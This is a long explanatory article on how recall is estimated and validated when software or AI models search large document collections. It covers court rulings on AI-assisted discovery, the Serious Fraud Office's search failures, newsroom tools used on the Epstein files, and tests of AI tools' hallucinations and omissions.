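Scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL) estimates its own recall from the weighted sample that people judge during training. On the Redgrave data, Cormack and Grossman set the cutoff where estimated recall equalled estimated precision. A reporter who cared more about omissions could set it further down the ranking.

Reviewers don't have to read more documents just because the collection is larger. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, found that a fixed amount of training was enough for collections ranging from thousands to millions of documents. The drawback, according to *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* (2018), is that the software stops learning when the training ends, which makes it less adaptable.

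The estimate is least certain where people sample only a small share of the documents. If they judge one document in 200 near the bottom of the ranking, each relevant one they find adds 200 to the estimated total, and if they find none, the estimate for that part is zero. The self-estimate also relies on the trainers' decisions being correct. Redgrave's contract reviewers often disagreed with the expert, so software trained on their decisions could estimate high recall by their standard but have much lower recall by the expert's. An elusion test with a different reader can reveal this.

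### Search agents on a fixed budget

Most of these methods assume that a person reads the ranked documents. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compare searches in which a model writes the queries and judges the results. At each step, the model either judges the next document in an existing list of results ("select") or creates a new list, usually with a new query, and judges its top document ("spawn"). The model can make a fixed number of judgements, J, and its score is the share of the relevant documents that it finds within that limit.

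Comparing agents that have judged the same number of documents shows whether one missed more because it searched badly, rather than because it stopped sooner. If two agents each judge 100 documents and one finds twice as many relevant ones, it made better choices about where to look. In the earlier example of the managers who received inspection reports, an agent that kept selecting from the results for "inspection report" would never reach the emails about "Q3 paperwork" unless it started a new list.

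Huo and colleagues tested four strategies with four ranking methods, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the documents and GPT-5 to write the new queries. The best combination paired SPLADE, a trained form of keyword search, with a strategy that wrote several versions of the query at the start and kept returning to whichever list had last produced a relevant document. This combination clearly beat every strategy that used the standard keyword formula, BM25, alone.

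For this comparison, Huo and colleagues set the judgement budget, J, equal to the number of relevant documents, R. A question with 50 relevant documents gets 50 judgements, and a perfect search finds all 50 documents. This budget makes questions of different sizes comparable, but they point out that it can't work as a stopping rule in practice, because nobody knows R for a new file.

They also tried stopping after 20, 30 or 50 irrelevant documents in a row, a rule a newsroom could use. The strategy with several queries again had the highest recall, but it needed more judgements because a relevant document from any list reset the count. These recall figures are probably too high because they count only documents that at least one search found and GPT-4o-mini judged relevant. A document that every search missed doesn't lower the score.

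A run of irrelevant documents is also weak evidence that no relevant ones are left. If 300 of the 99,100 rejected documents were relevant and someone read them all in random order, there would still be an 86% chance that the first 50 were all irrelevant.

### Asking the model to check itself

If a model has only its earlier results to work from, asking it "Did you miss anything?" can't establish an upper limit on how much it missed, although asking is much quicker than reading 1,500 documents.

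Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a general version of this. Suppose a tool returns the same 900 documents from two files of 100,000, and that none of the 99,100 rejected documents is relevant in the first file but all of them are in the second. Anyone who judges only the 900 gets the same result for both files, so those judgements can't rule out any number of misses from none to 99,100. The proof also applies to a model that reviews its own answer without looking at anything new, although it isn't about chatbots.

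It is worth asking the model whether it missed anything, because it may run more searches before it replies. If it finds another relevant document, that shows the first answer was incomplete. Finding nothing doesn't show that the answer was complete, since the new searches may have missed documents too.

Running the whole search again has the same weakness as comparing two similar searches, usually in a more extreme form, because agreement between the runs shows only that the model is consistent. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant documents, and two runs of the same model each find 700 of them, with 690 in common. Each run's true recall is 70%, but capture-recapture would estimate a total of 710 relevant documents and a recall of almost 99%.

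The safest choice for judging the random sample is a person who knows the subject. The tool has already rejected the four relevant documents in that sample. If the same model rejects them again, the sample will appear to contain no relevant documents, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of 198 missed documents when the true number is 300. A different model might recognise some of the four.

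### One decisive document

Suppose the only missed document that matters is the March memo warning the directors about the valve. A random sample of 1,500 out of 99,100 documents has a 1.5% chance of including it. If the sample leaves it out, the reporter would wrongly write that the directors first learned of the problem in June, whether the estimated recall was 73% or even 100%.

A larger sample helps little until it includes nearly all the documents. The table shows how many of the 99,100 documents someone would have to read, without finding a relevant one, to rule out a given number of misses with 95% confidence.

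| To rule out this many missed documents or more | Documents to read |
|---|---|
| 300 | 985 |
| 100 | 2,925 |
| 10 | 25,654 |
| 1 | 94,145 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without some knowledge of where the missed documents are likely to be, the number of documents an auditor must read to rule out a given number of misses grows roughly in proportion to the size of the pile divided by that number. This holds even if the auditor chooses each document in light of the earlier ones.

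But reporters usually know something about where a decisive document would be. A memo warning the directors before June would probably carry a date before June and a director's name. Suppose 1,200 of the rejected documents were sent to or from a director before June. One person could read them in 20 hours, less time than the elusion test takes, and would have a good chance of recognising the memo. The set should also include attachments, documents with missing or doubtful dates, and scans the software couldn't read, because the memo may be a scanned page with no date in the index.

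## What courts require of AI-assisted document review

US courts require a party to a civil case to make a reasonable search for relevant documents, at a cost in proportion to what is at stake. They don't require the party to find every one, so a search can meet the standard and still miss an important document. Anyone who later works with the documents, including a reporter who reads them in the court record, has only what that search found.

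### The rules and the older cases

Two parts of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set the US standard. One, Rule 26(b)(1), limits discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to material that is relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts weigh factors such as the money in dispute, the parties' resources, the importance of the documents to the outcome, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Spending $200,000 to raise recall from 80% to 90% might be proportionate in a billion-dollar antitrust case but not in a dispute over a $50,000 invoice.

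Rule 26(g) makes a lawyer responsible for the search. The lawyer must sign each response to a request for documents, certifying that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. A court must sanction a lawyer who breaks this rule without substantial justification. Neither rule sets a minimum recall.

Courts applied these rules to technology-assisted review (TAR) long before generative AI. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, became the first US judge to approve its use. The plaintiffs objected that no lawyer could certify a TAR production as complete. Peck replied that no lawyer could honestly certify that for any search method in a case with more than three million emails, and that Rule 26(g) didn't require it.

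In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck treated the right to use technology-assisted review (TAR) as settled law and warned against holding it to a higher standard than keywords or human review. A year later, in *Hyles v. New York City*, he refused to make the city use TAR even though he thought it would work better than the keywords the city preferred. He reasoned that the producing party could choose its method as long as the result was reasonable.

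### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

The best-known ruling on generative AI review so far rested on the same freedom of choice. Subscribers to LinkedIn Premium accuse the company of monopolising its market and overcharging them. LinkedIn had agreed to search the files of 19 people, known as custodians, and in May 2026 it told the subscribers how it would do so. It would first apply 25 search strings, then run Relativity's aiR, the generative tool in the Redgrave study, on the documents that matched. According to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), LinkedIn used no training set, let aiR make the final decisions and had people check only samples.

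The plaintiffs asked the court to bar LinkedIn from using the search strings and require it to run aiR on every document. Their argument had some merit in principle. If the strings matched 70% of the responsive documents and aiR recognised 88% of those, overall recall would be about 62%.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request on 30 June. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons. The plaintiffs had not argued that the 25 strings were too narrow, and had not complained when LinkedIn disclosed them. Two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of files, so running aiR on all 19 custodians' files would have meant processing several terabytes. She also cited *Livingston* and *Biomet*, earlier decisions in which courts had accepted keyword culling before TAR (DLA Piper, 2026). But she ordered the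 two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return to court if the two sides couldn't agree on changes.

The burden argument may weaken over time. At the prices and document lengths used earlier, running a million documents through a mid-range general-purpose model would cost roughly $14,000. However, the costs Judge Beeler listed were for processing, hosting and human review, and a cheaper model would not reduce any of these by much.

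The plaintiffs also wanted aiR's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking its decisions. Judge Beeler treated this as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than into the facts of the case. Courts disfavour such requests and usually grant them only if the requesting party can show a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs cited only the 204,444 documents left after the search strings were applied, and she ruled that the count alone did not show a deficiency. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose whether it intended to filter documents with TAR. Judge Beeler classed aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had complied by disclosing that it would use the tool.

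According to DLA Piper, the plaintiffs didn't challenge aiR's role in making the final decisions, so the judge never had to decide whether that role was reasonable. She also had no evidence about how well aiR performed in this case, because she had refused the request for it. HaystackID's *“Search, Forward” with AI* therefore overstates the ruling when it compares it to *Da Silva Moore* as judicial approval of a new kind of review.

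### *James v. Cerebras*

A week later, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman, in the same federal district, signed a protocol that gives the requesting party much of what Judge Beeler had refused. The two sides in *James v. Cerebras Systems* had negotiated it themselves. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists its terms. (ESI is electronically stored information.)

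| | *Cerebras*, by agreement | *Schulte*, after a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Identity, version and hosting of every model | LinkedIn named aiR |
| Prompts | All of them, with any later change marked up within three business days | No ruling |
| Filtering before the AI | Search terms, dates, custodians and removal of duplicates | LinkedIn disclosed its 25 search strings |
| Files the AI can't handle | Types of file, and how people will review them | No ruling |
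| Validation | Method, sample size and an elusion limit of 3% | Court refused elusion estimates and error rate |
| Who has to show what | Producing party shows that its review passed | Requesting party shows a specific defect |

ACEDS adds that a party that wants to filter with both search terms and AI must disclose this, compare the number of hits with and without the double filter, and let the other side sample the excluded documents. These steps would have addressed the *Schulte* plaintiffs' main concern.

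Judge Illman only approved terms that both sides wanted, and nothing suggests that he would have imposed them on an unwilling party. The two cases are therefore weak evidence for ACEDS's claim that judges in the same district take opposite views of generative AI. ACEDS's better lesson is that a party that wants to see its opponent's validation results should negotiate for them at the start.

The 3% limit on elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, is weaker than it looks. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* quotes the clause as a firm requirement that elusion "shall not exceed 3%". If 1% of documents are relevant, a tool that returned nothing would have an elusion of 1% and pass. The limit means more after keyword filtering, when relevant documents are common. If 30,000 of 100,000 filtered documents are relevant and the tool rejects 70,000, an elusion of 3%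 is 2,100 missed documents and a recall of 93%. That recall doesn't count any relevant documents the keyword filter removed. A requirement to report recall for the whole process would have been harder to meet by accident.

### Other orders

Litigants were already arguing about validation before *Schulte*. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the two sides disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion and how exact the test should be, according to Sidley. The plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of error of two points, and the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of five. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' proposal would require reading about 3,400 documents and the defendants' 385.

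In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided in principle with artists suing the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion, after the defendants' draft protocol left out validation (*Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol*, 2025). EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* quotes the court as saying that a protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures". Read with *Schulte*, this suggests that parties should ask for validation before the court approves a protocol, because the artists were still arguing over the contents of theirs, while LinkedIn's opponents already had one that didn't require validation.

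The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *ESI Protocol Order* (July 2026) gives the parties in the *Pacific Inpatient* case 50 days from the first responses to document requests to agree on a protocol for technology-assisted review (TAR) and AI or send the judge their arguments. The order is more specific about keyword searches. A party has to disclose its search software, the version number, the words the software ignores and the syntax it uses, and explain how it will review files with too little searchable text. If it produces an email with an attachment that its software can't open, it has to insert a page marked "File Could Not Be Processed".

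These duties help an opponent see gaps in coverage, much as a ledger does for a reporter. The order also requires a party to hand over any responsive document it already knows about, even if the search missed it. A company whose lawyers had seen the March memo couldn't withhold it on the grounds that the software had ranked it too low.

Someone who uses AI to search documents received from the other side, as a reporter would, may have to disclose the prompts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, the historian Naomi Oreskes, an expert witness for the foundation, and her research assistant used a commercial AI tool to pick out potentially relevant documents from the defendants' productions. Shell sought the prompts. The foundation replied that they had used "search terms", not prompts, but the research assistant had written "prompts" in a sworn declaration, according to Dechert. The magistrate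 judge ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or swear that none existed.

Mayer Brown (2026) believes this is the first federal decision to make an expert disclose AI prompts as part of her method. The foundation objected, and the district court stayed the order until it could rule on the objection. The order's reasoning is that an expert's opinion about what a company knew depends on which documents she read, so the other side has an interest in how she chose them.

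### Should the other side see the prompts and the results?

Lawyers for producing parties start from the principle in *Hyles* that a party knows its own records best. The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) describes *Schulte* as an application of that settled principle. *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* (Davies, Wenzel and Guruli, 2026) makes the producing side's case against demands for strict validation protocols. Another argument is fairness, since few people ever demanded error rates from contract reviewers. Holland & Knight (2026) complain that opponents and the government sometimes treat AI as if it removed the burden of discovery, when companies adopt it to cut costs and not to widen the search.

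Lawyers may also object to disclosing prompts because a prompt that tells the model what matters in the case may reveal their strategy, which US law protects as work product. The editor of eDiscovery Today was surprised that the *Cerebras* parties gave up this protection, and the e-discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger said on her podcast that she would never agree to do so. ACEDS mentions two cases, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, in which courts protected litigants' own prompts, but those litigants were using AI to work on their own side of a case. A prompt used to select which documents the opponent receives more closely resembles a list of search terms, which parties routinely exchange.

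The requesting party's best argument against the rule in *Schulte* is that it is close to circular. The party has to show a specific defect in the production before it can see the validation results, but the evidence of a defect is mostly in the documents it hasn't received. It can still find some omissions from the traces they leave. The production may include a reply without the email it answers, or a supplier may produce a letter that the defendant should have had too, but a memo that nobody answered or forwarded leaves no such trace.

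The case for disclosing results is stronger than the case for disclosing prompts. Someone who reads a prompt can notice that it omits a subject, but can't tell from the wording whether the model found 60% of the relevant documents or 90%. A sample of the rejected documents gives a direct estimate, and the resulting figures reveal almost nothing about strategy. In *Rio Tinto*, Peck similarly suggested recall estimates and samples of rejected documents as alternatives to disclosing the training set. LinkedIn had already promised to check samples of aiR's decisions, so reporting the results would probably have added little burden. Producing parties fear, with some reason, that any figure short of 100% will lead to another round of motions. Agreeing on an acceptable figure beforehand would prevent much of that.

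Courts have not settled what parties must disclose about AI-assisted document review. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier decisions on disclosure in technology-assisted review (TAR) as split and the status of prompts as an open question. It also cites an order of 2 July 2026, from the same district as *Schulte*, that required a party to disclose a sample of the non-responsive documents from its training set.

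### How a litigator validates a review

Because Rule 26(g) requires a signature, a careful lawyer tests an AI review even if no one else will see the results. Suppose 200,000 documents remain after filtering, and the software can't extract text from 5,000 of them. Those 5,000 go to human reviewers, and the other 195,000 go to the model.

A senior lawyer judges a random test set of 500 documents and marks 100 as relevant. The first version of the prompt finds 72 of them. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* reports that tools like aiR give a rationale and citations for each decision, so the lawyer can read why the model rejected the other 28. Many turn out to use a code name for the project. The lawyer adds the code name to the prompt and tightens a vague phrase, and the third version finds 92.

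That 92% is too high, because the lawyer had seen those documents when writing the prompt. On a fresh set of 500, the same prompt finds 83 of the 99 relevant documents, or 84%. The lawyer uses this second figure to decide whether the prompt is ready. If it is, the lawyer freezes the prompt and the model version and runs them on the whole file.

The model returns 40,000 documents, of which about 33,000 are relevant, judging by a sample. It rejects 155,000. Someone who can't see the model's decisions reads 2,400 of the rejected documents and finds 96 relevant, or 4%. That suggests about 6,200 missed documents and a recall of 84%. This review would fail under the *Cerebras* limit, although it found a far larger share of the relevant documents than many human teams do.

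The lawyer then reads the 96 misses. If most are short replies such as "fine by me", the model probably needs the rest of each email thread. A second run on the rejected documents, with the threads included, returns 5,000 more, about 4,000 of them relevant. A new sample of 2,400 from the remaining 150,000 contains 35 relevant documents, so estimated recall is about 94%.

Before signing, the lawyer should save the prompts, the model's name and version, every decision, both samples and the list of files that people reviewed by hand. The provider may have withdrawn the model by the time an opponent asks questions, after which nobody could repeat the run. The lawyer also needs a sample of the documents that the original filters removed, because the figures above describe only the 195,000 that the model received.

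### English disclosure and the Serious Fraud Office

In England and Wales, where the exchange of documents is called disclosure, the standard is also a reasonable and proportionate search. The High Court first approved TAR in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), relying partly on *Da Silva Moore*. In the main business courts, the parties must now discuss their search methods early. They are also expected to explain on the standard form why they decided against TAR for a large collection, particularly one above 50,000 documents. Whittaker, in *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, suggests that the reasoning in *Schulte* may appeal to English practitioners. But the duty to discuss methods beforehand gives an English litigant a chance to question them, which LinkedIn's opponents mostly did not take.

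Missed documents are less acceptable in criminal cases. A prosecutor must disclose material that might reasonably undermine the prosecution or help the defence, and failing to disclose a single such document can make a conviction unsafe. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and corruption, has had to review old cases because its software may have missed some of this material.

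If certain punctuation marks followed a word, the software, Autonomy Introspect, found the word only if the search term included the same mark. If a comma was one of those marks, a search for "valve" would have missed every "valve" followed by a comma. In the prosecution of former executives of the security company G4S, this initially hid vast volumes of relevant documents, according to the Law Gazette. The defence team discovered the problem. A freedom-of-information request to the Serious Fraud Office quotes a letter in which the office admitted that two unrelated case teams hadn't known about the feature.

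After the G4S case collapsed, the Serious Fraud Office identified 66 past cases that had used Autonomy and ended in convictions. In its latest update, the office reported that only three remained to be reviewed and that it had found nothing to cast doubt on any conviction. A defence lawyer writing in the Law Gazette objects that it is unclear in how many of these cases the office reran the searches. If reviewers only reread what the original searches had found, they would have had little chance of finding what those searches missed.

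The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) also found an encoding problem in its newer system, Axcelerate, that changed how some words appeared. It says it has corrected the problem. In November 2025, near the end of the Autonomy review, staff discovered that the old system had not fully unpacked some container files, which hold other files. In about 20 cases, some items may never have been available for review, the Law Gazette reported. The SFO had resolved one of those cases by then, with no sign of missed material.

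This episode is the best evidence here for letting the other side examine a search, although it didn't involve generative AI. According to the defence lawyer in the Law Gazette, some of the SFO's e-discovery staff appear to have known about the punctuation feature but either didn't tell the case teams or didn't fully appreciate its consequences. A defence team, which had reason to be suspicious, found the problem. The Massachusetts order would make such a defect easier to find because it requires each side to disclose its search syntax. A general statement that the SFO was using search software would not have helped.

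### The Justice Department's review of the Epstein files

The US Justice Department faced a stricter initial requirement for releasing its files on Jeffrey Epstein than parties face in a civil production. Congress ordered the department to publish the records by 19 December 2025, with exceptions such as victims' personal information. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court (2026), the department released about 3.5 million pages in all, on four days that December and on 30 January 2026, and then announced that it had complied.

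Speed was a problem from the beginning. In late December, Groves and Kim (2025), in *DOJ Epstein review swells to 5.2 million files, over 400 attorneys*, gave the size of the task on the word of an unnamed source. The number of reviewers reportedly later passed 500, with a target of 1,000 pages a day each. Over an eight-hour day, that is 29 seconds a page to decide whether to release it and what to black out. (The 5.2 million files and the 3.5 million pages are different units, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the department withheld.)

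The reviewers made mistakes both in what they released and in what they withheld. In March 2026, a woman who says that Epstein abused her sued the government and Google over the publication of victims' names, phone numbers and photos (Bloomberg Government, *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*, 2026). The plaintiffs say more than 100 survivors were affected. The Justice Department says the disclosure wasn't wilful (Konnath, *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*, 2026).

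A lawsuit by Katie Phang, a lawyer and independent journalist who accuses the department of improperly withholding information, revealed the opposite mistake. Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to give him ten documents without redactions. When it complied, it admitted that it had wrongly blacked out one of Epstein's own email addresses, but it defended nearly all its other redactions, according to Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026). Redactions like that one also cause omissions later, because a reporter who searches for the address won't find the pages where it is blacked out.

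In November 2026, the department filed a sworn declaration about how it conducted the review. Michael Popok, a trial lawyer who hosts the *Legal AF* podcast, reported that the declaration names Everlaw, a commercial document review platform, running on Amazon's cloud. Phang's and Popok's claims about AI go beyond those details.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The department reviewed the files on Everlaw | The declaration, as Popok reports it |
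| The department did not translate foreign-language files | The government's position, which Popok disputes |
| Staff probably used Everlaw's translation function | Popok's inference from the fact that the platform has one |
| AI software redacted and withheld documents | Phang's description of the filing |
| Someone may have told the software to redact Epstein's address | A question that Phang raised |

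*DOJ SLIPS UP and ADMITS it used Translation and AI Software* (Legal AF, 2026) uses the word "likely" about translation. A week later, Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026) reported Popok's argument that the declaration undermines the government's claim about foreign-language files. Phang (2026) wrote that the department "used AI software to redact & withhold documents", and Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) reported that she called the new filings a huge admission.

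Using Everlaw doesn't establish any of this. The platform has generative AI features, but lawyers also use it to store documents, search them by keyword and black out text by hand. A department with hundreds of reviewers would need a platform like this even if no AI model made any decisions. Popok's point about translation has the same weakness, because having a translation feature doesn't show that the department used it. If the department left foreign-language files untranslated, the more worrying question is how reviewers who couldn't read them decided what to release.

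In a MeidasTouch Network clip (2026), Phang asked a better question, which was whether someone at the department had entered an instruction to find and redact the email address. An ordinary search-and-redact command could have done this without AI, or a tired reviewer who had been told to protect personal details could have blacked out the address by hand. Review platforms usually log who applied each redaction and when. The log for those ten documents would show whether a person or a batch command covered the address, and the department could give the log to the judge along with the unredacted pages.

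## How newsrooms use and check these tools

Reporters could get around only some of the Justice Department's redactions in the Epstein files, and no newsroom had enough people to read three million released pages. The larger newsrooms used software to help choose which pages to read, then checked what it found against the original documents. This check works well against invented quotations but does little to reveal documents that the software missed.

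### The Times and the Epstein files

Two weeks after the main release of the Epstein files on 30 January 2026, about 24 New York Times journalists had reviewed roughly 3% of the material, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*, which summarises the Times's own account. Three per cent of three million pages is 90,000, or about 270 pages a day for each journalist. At that pace, reading everything would take about 15 months.

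Software influenced which pages journalists read first. Times engineers built tools that copied search results from the department's website into spreadsheets, as well as a system that scanned all three million pages, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford. They added semantic search, which matches passages by meaning rather than exact words. AI also sorted the documents into categories and extracted text from images, audio and video.

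The Times gives more detail in an award entry, the Online News Association's *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. One of its tools, the Epstein Files Engine, is an agent that answers reporters' questions about the files. It combines duplicate-detection software with the paper's existing knowledge and returns leads with citations in minutes. The entry gives no figure for the share of relevant documents the agent finds, and like any search agent, it may stop searching too early.

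The condition of the files made omissions more likely. Times journalists found broken links, files that disappeared from the site and later came back, duplicates with inconsistent redactions, and many typing errors, some by Epstein and some by software. The Italian magazine Internazionale noted that a detail blacked out in one email exchange sometimes appears in another. A newsroom that removes near-duplicates to save time may therefore discard the only copy that shows a given detail.

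Before the release, Times reporters had listed about 30 names and the main questions they wanted to investigate. Kirsten Danis, an investigations editor, told the Reuters Institute that they knew dozens of terms to search for, but “the real challenge is finding the unknowns”. Semantic search can find documents that describe a subject in unfamiliar words, but someone still has to think of searching for that subject.

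### Why Cheatsheet is a spreadsheet

*Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes Cheatsheet, the Times's main AI tool for investigations, which looks like a spreadsheet rather than a chatbot. A reporter uploads a dataset, such as police records, and picks a "recipe", a tested workflow for one task, such as translating or extracting quotations. The recipe processes one column and writes its results in a new one. Reporters can chain recipes, for example to extract the text of social media posts and then translate it. Cheatsheet labels every AI-generated column to remind reporters to verify it.

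In *Divining data* (Jordaan, 2025), Zach Seward, the newspaper's editorial director of AI initiatives, explains that the newsroom's rule is never to trust a language model. Reporters have to return to the original material before anything goes into a story, so Cheatsheet's layout links each result to its source. A reporter who wants to quote a video, for example, can check the exact words and their context. Freedman (2026), who developed Cheatsheet, warned in the summary of a conference talk that AI is in many ways "not useful, or even actively harmful" to journalism.

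A spreadsheet also makes some omissions easier to find than a chatbot's answer, which shows only the documents it used. Every document in the spreadsheet keeps its row, including those the model marked as irrelevant, so a reporter can sort the column and read some of the rejected ones. But this helps only if the reporter uploads the full set of documents. When the rows come from a website's search results, as some did for the Epstein files, a document that the search missed has no row.

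Other newsrooms may soon be able to use Cheatsheet, which the Times plans to make open source. NLGJA (2026), an association of LGBTQ journalists, hosted a session in September on those plans and on why the Times had avoided a "black box" chat interface.

The Times uses a separate system, Stet, to check AI-generated summaries of its own articles. Editors wrote a scoring guide that lists specific faults. Software scores every summary against the guide, and editors read a random sample. One fault is failing to convey the main point of the story. Editors can recognise this omission because they can read the whole article, but they couldn't read all the source material for a summary of three million pages.

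### Practices at other newsrooms

The BBC copied the Epstein files into its own database because the official site was too hard to search. Ravin Sampat, a BBC news editor, told the Reuters Institute that his colleagues avoided common words such as "investment" and searched for less common terms. This keeps the list of results short enough to read, but it misses every relevant document that uses only common words.

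Before the Epstein files were released, the Guardian wrote a detailed plan that assigned each reporter specific searches, including variations such as property names and addresses. It searched the files with its own system, Giant. George Zornick, an editor there, uses AI only as a starting point because it can misread context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein. The Miami Herald loads the files into both Google's Pinpoint, for its text recognition, and Everlaw, which it finds more stable for reviewing documents. If the two programs extract text differently, one may find a name that the other misread.

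One of the BBC's most important stories came from a listener who searched the files for initials, shortened names and places. The listener found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. A BBC team was already working on Mountbatten-Windsor and might have found the email eventually, but the listener used different search terms and found it first. Police arrested him later that month on suspicion of misconduct in public office.

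BBC Eye, a documentary investigations unit, came closer to a full review in its work on Russian nationalist groups. Its system, Haystack, collected 10,000 social media posts and produced about 55,000 ratings of them on matters such as raids on migrants and calls for violence, according to Al Jazeera's *ثورة في صحافة الاستقصاء* ("A revolution in investigative journalism"). The team got better results when the model could choose only "yes", "no" or "unsure" than when it could choose grades such as "maybe" and "definitely". Reporters who spoke no Russian could find leads this way, including euphemisms for migrant workers, and then check them with experts.

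### Tests for invented claims

In mid-2025, Hagar and colleagues tested three tools on their collection of 300 documents about the fight over banning TikTok. They wrote five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to point-by-point details of particular court cases. They asked each tool every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except for ChatGPT, which could not take 300. One researcher then checked every sentence of the 40 answers for hallucinations.

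| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |
| All three | 40 | 12 (30%) | 3 |

Hagar and colleagues give these counts as 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT in their results section, but their methods section states that ChatGPT was the tool with 10 answers. Their other figures also suggest that they accidentally swapped the counts. Combined with the paper's averages, the counts in the table imply 36 hallucinations in total, so the five most serious ones are 14%, which matches the percentage in the paper. The counts in the results section would imply 31 hallucinations, and the five would be 16%.

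Most of the hallucinations were overstatements rather than made-up names or numbers. The tools described a document's intended audience when nothing in the document indicated one. They also dropped attributions, so a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. In one of the serious cases, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the source it cited did not claim.

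NotebookLM's lower rate may be due to chance. If it and Gemini were equally prone to hallucinate, a difference at least as large as the one observed, 2 answers versus 6, would occur about one time in five. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional, and the makers have since updated all three products.

The test also didn't measure omissions. A tool that writes less has fewer chances to hallucinate, so leaving things out could improve its score. The test therefore doesn't show that a reporter who uses NotebookLM will miss less.

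Glenn Kessler, a former Washington Post fact-checker who works with the company Sourcebase, wrote in *How You Can Use AI to Investigate Epstein* that its tool avoids the risk of hallucinations because it relies only on source documents. NotebookLM also answers from documents its users supply, but it still hallucinated in two of 15 answers. In *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line*, Kessler later made the more modest claim that Sourcebase's citations let reporters check whether an answer is right. The citations are useful, but reporters can use them to check only what the answer includes.

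In a companion study, Hagar and colleagues tested small models on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, so that confidential documents could stay in the newsroom. Their system works in five stages over two to three hours. It summarises the collection from headers and short extracts, plans five to seven lines of search, and writes a report with citations on each. A model then scores the reports, and the system merges those that pass into a final brief.

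The table shows the average hallucination score per report. A minor hallucination counts as 1, a major one as 2 and a critical one as 3.

| Model | 64 documents on AI and the environment | 292 documents on Trump's Scottish golf course |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.57 | Not enough memory |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.50 | 1.50 |

GPT-OSS did much worse on the environment, probably because it had learned a lot about the subject in training. It often referred to facts and documents it had not found in its searches. A model that does well on obscure business records may therefore be less reliable on a subject in the news.

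Material can drop out at several stages of this system. The search plan is based on headers and extracts, so the system may never search for a subject that appears only deep inside the documents. The scoring model can reject an entire report. The final stage merges reports without correcting their errors, and in one run Qwen added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation there.

Qwen and GPT-OSS reliably reported when a search found no relevant documents, and GPT-OSS also kept a detailed log of what it had tried. A reporter needs such a log to write that a file doesn't mention something.

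### Tests for missing material

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, and her team measured omissions by AI tools in *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Tangermann quotes the main results in *Tests Show That Top AI Models Are Making Disastrous Errors*.

Testers asked five AI research tools to list papers related to four academic papers, then compared each list with the papers cited in the originals' literature reviews. Most tools found less than 6% of the cited papers, and often none. Semantic Scholar was the exception, finding about half of them for one of the four papers. The tools could also present a different scientific consensus when given the same prompts again.

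Differences in taste may explain part of the gap, as they may in *TaxoBench*, where the best research agent found about a quarter of the papers that experts had chosen. But 6% is probably too low for taste to explain all of it. Schellmann points out that a reporter who relies on an incomplete list may miss published criticism of the new study and present its findings as more certain than they are.

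The other test used transcripts and minutes of local government meetings. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short summaries with almost no hallucinations. In summaries of about 500 words, they left out roughly half of the facts, did worse than people, and hallucinated more often. A single meeting's transcript should fit in these models' context windows, so a failed search probably didn't cause the omissions. Newer models may do better, but a reporter who relied on such a summary instead of attending a council meeting could have missed an important vote.

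### Does a reporter need every document?

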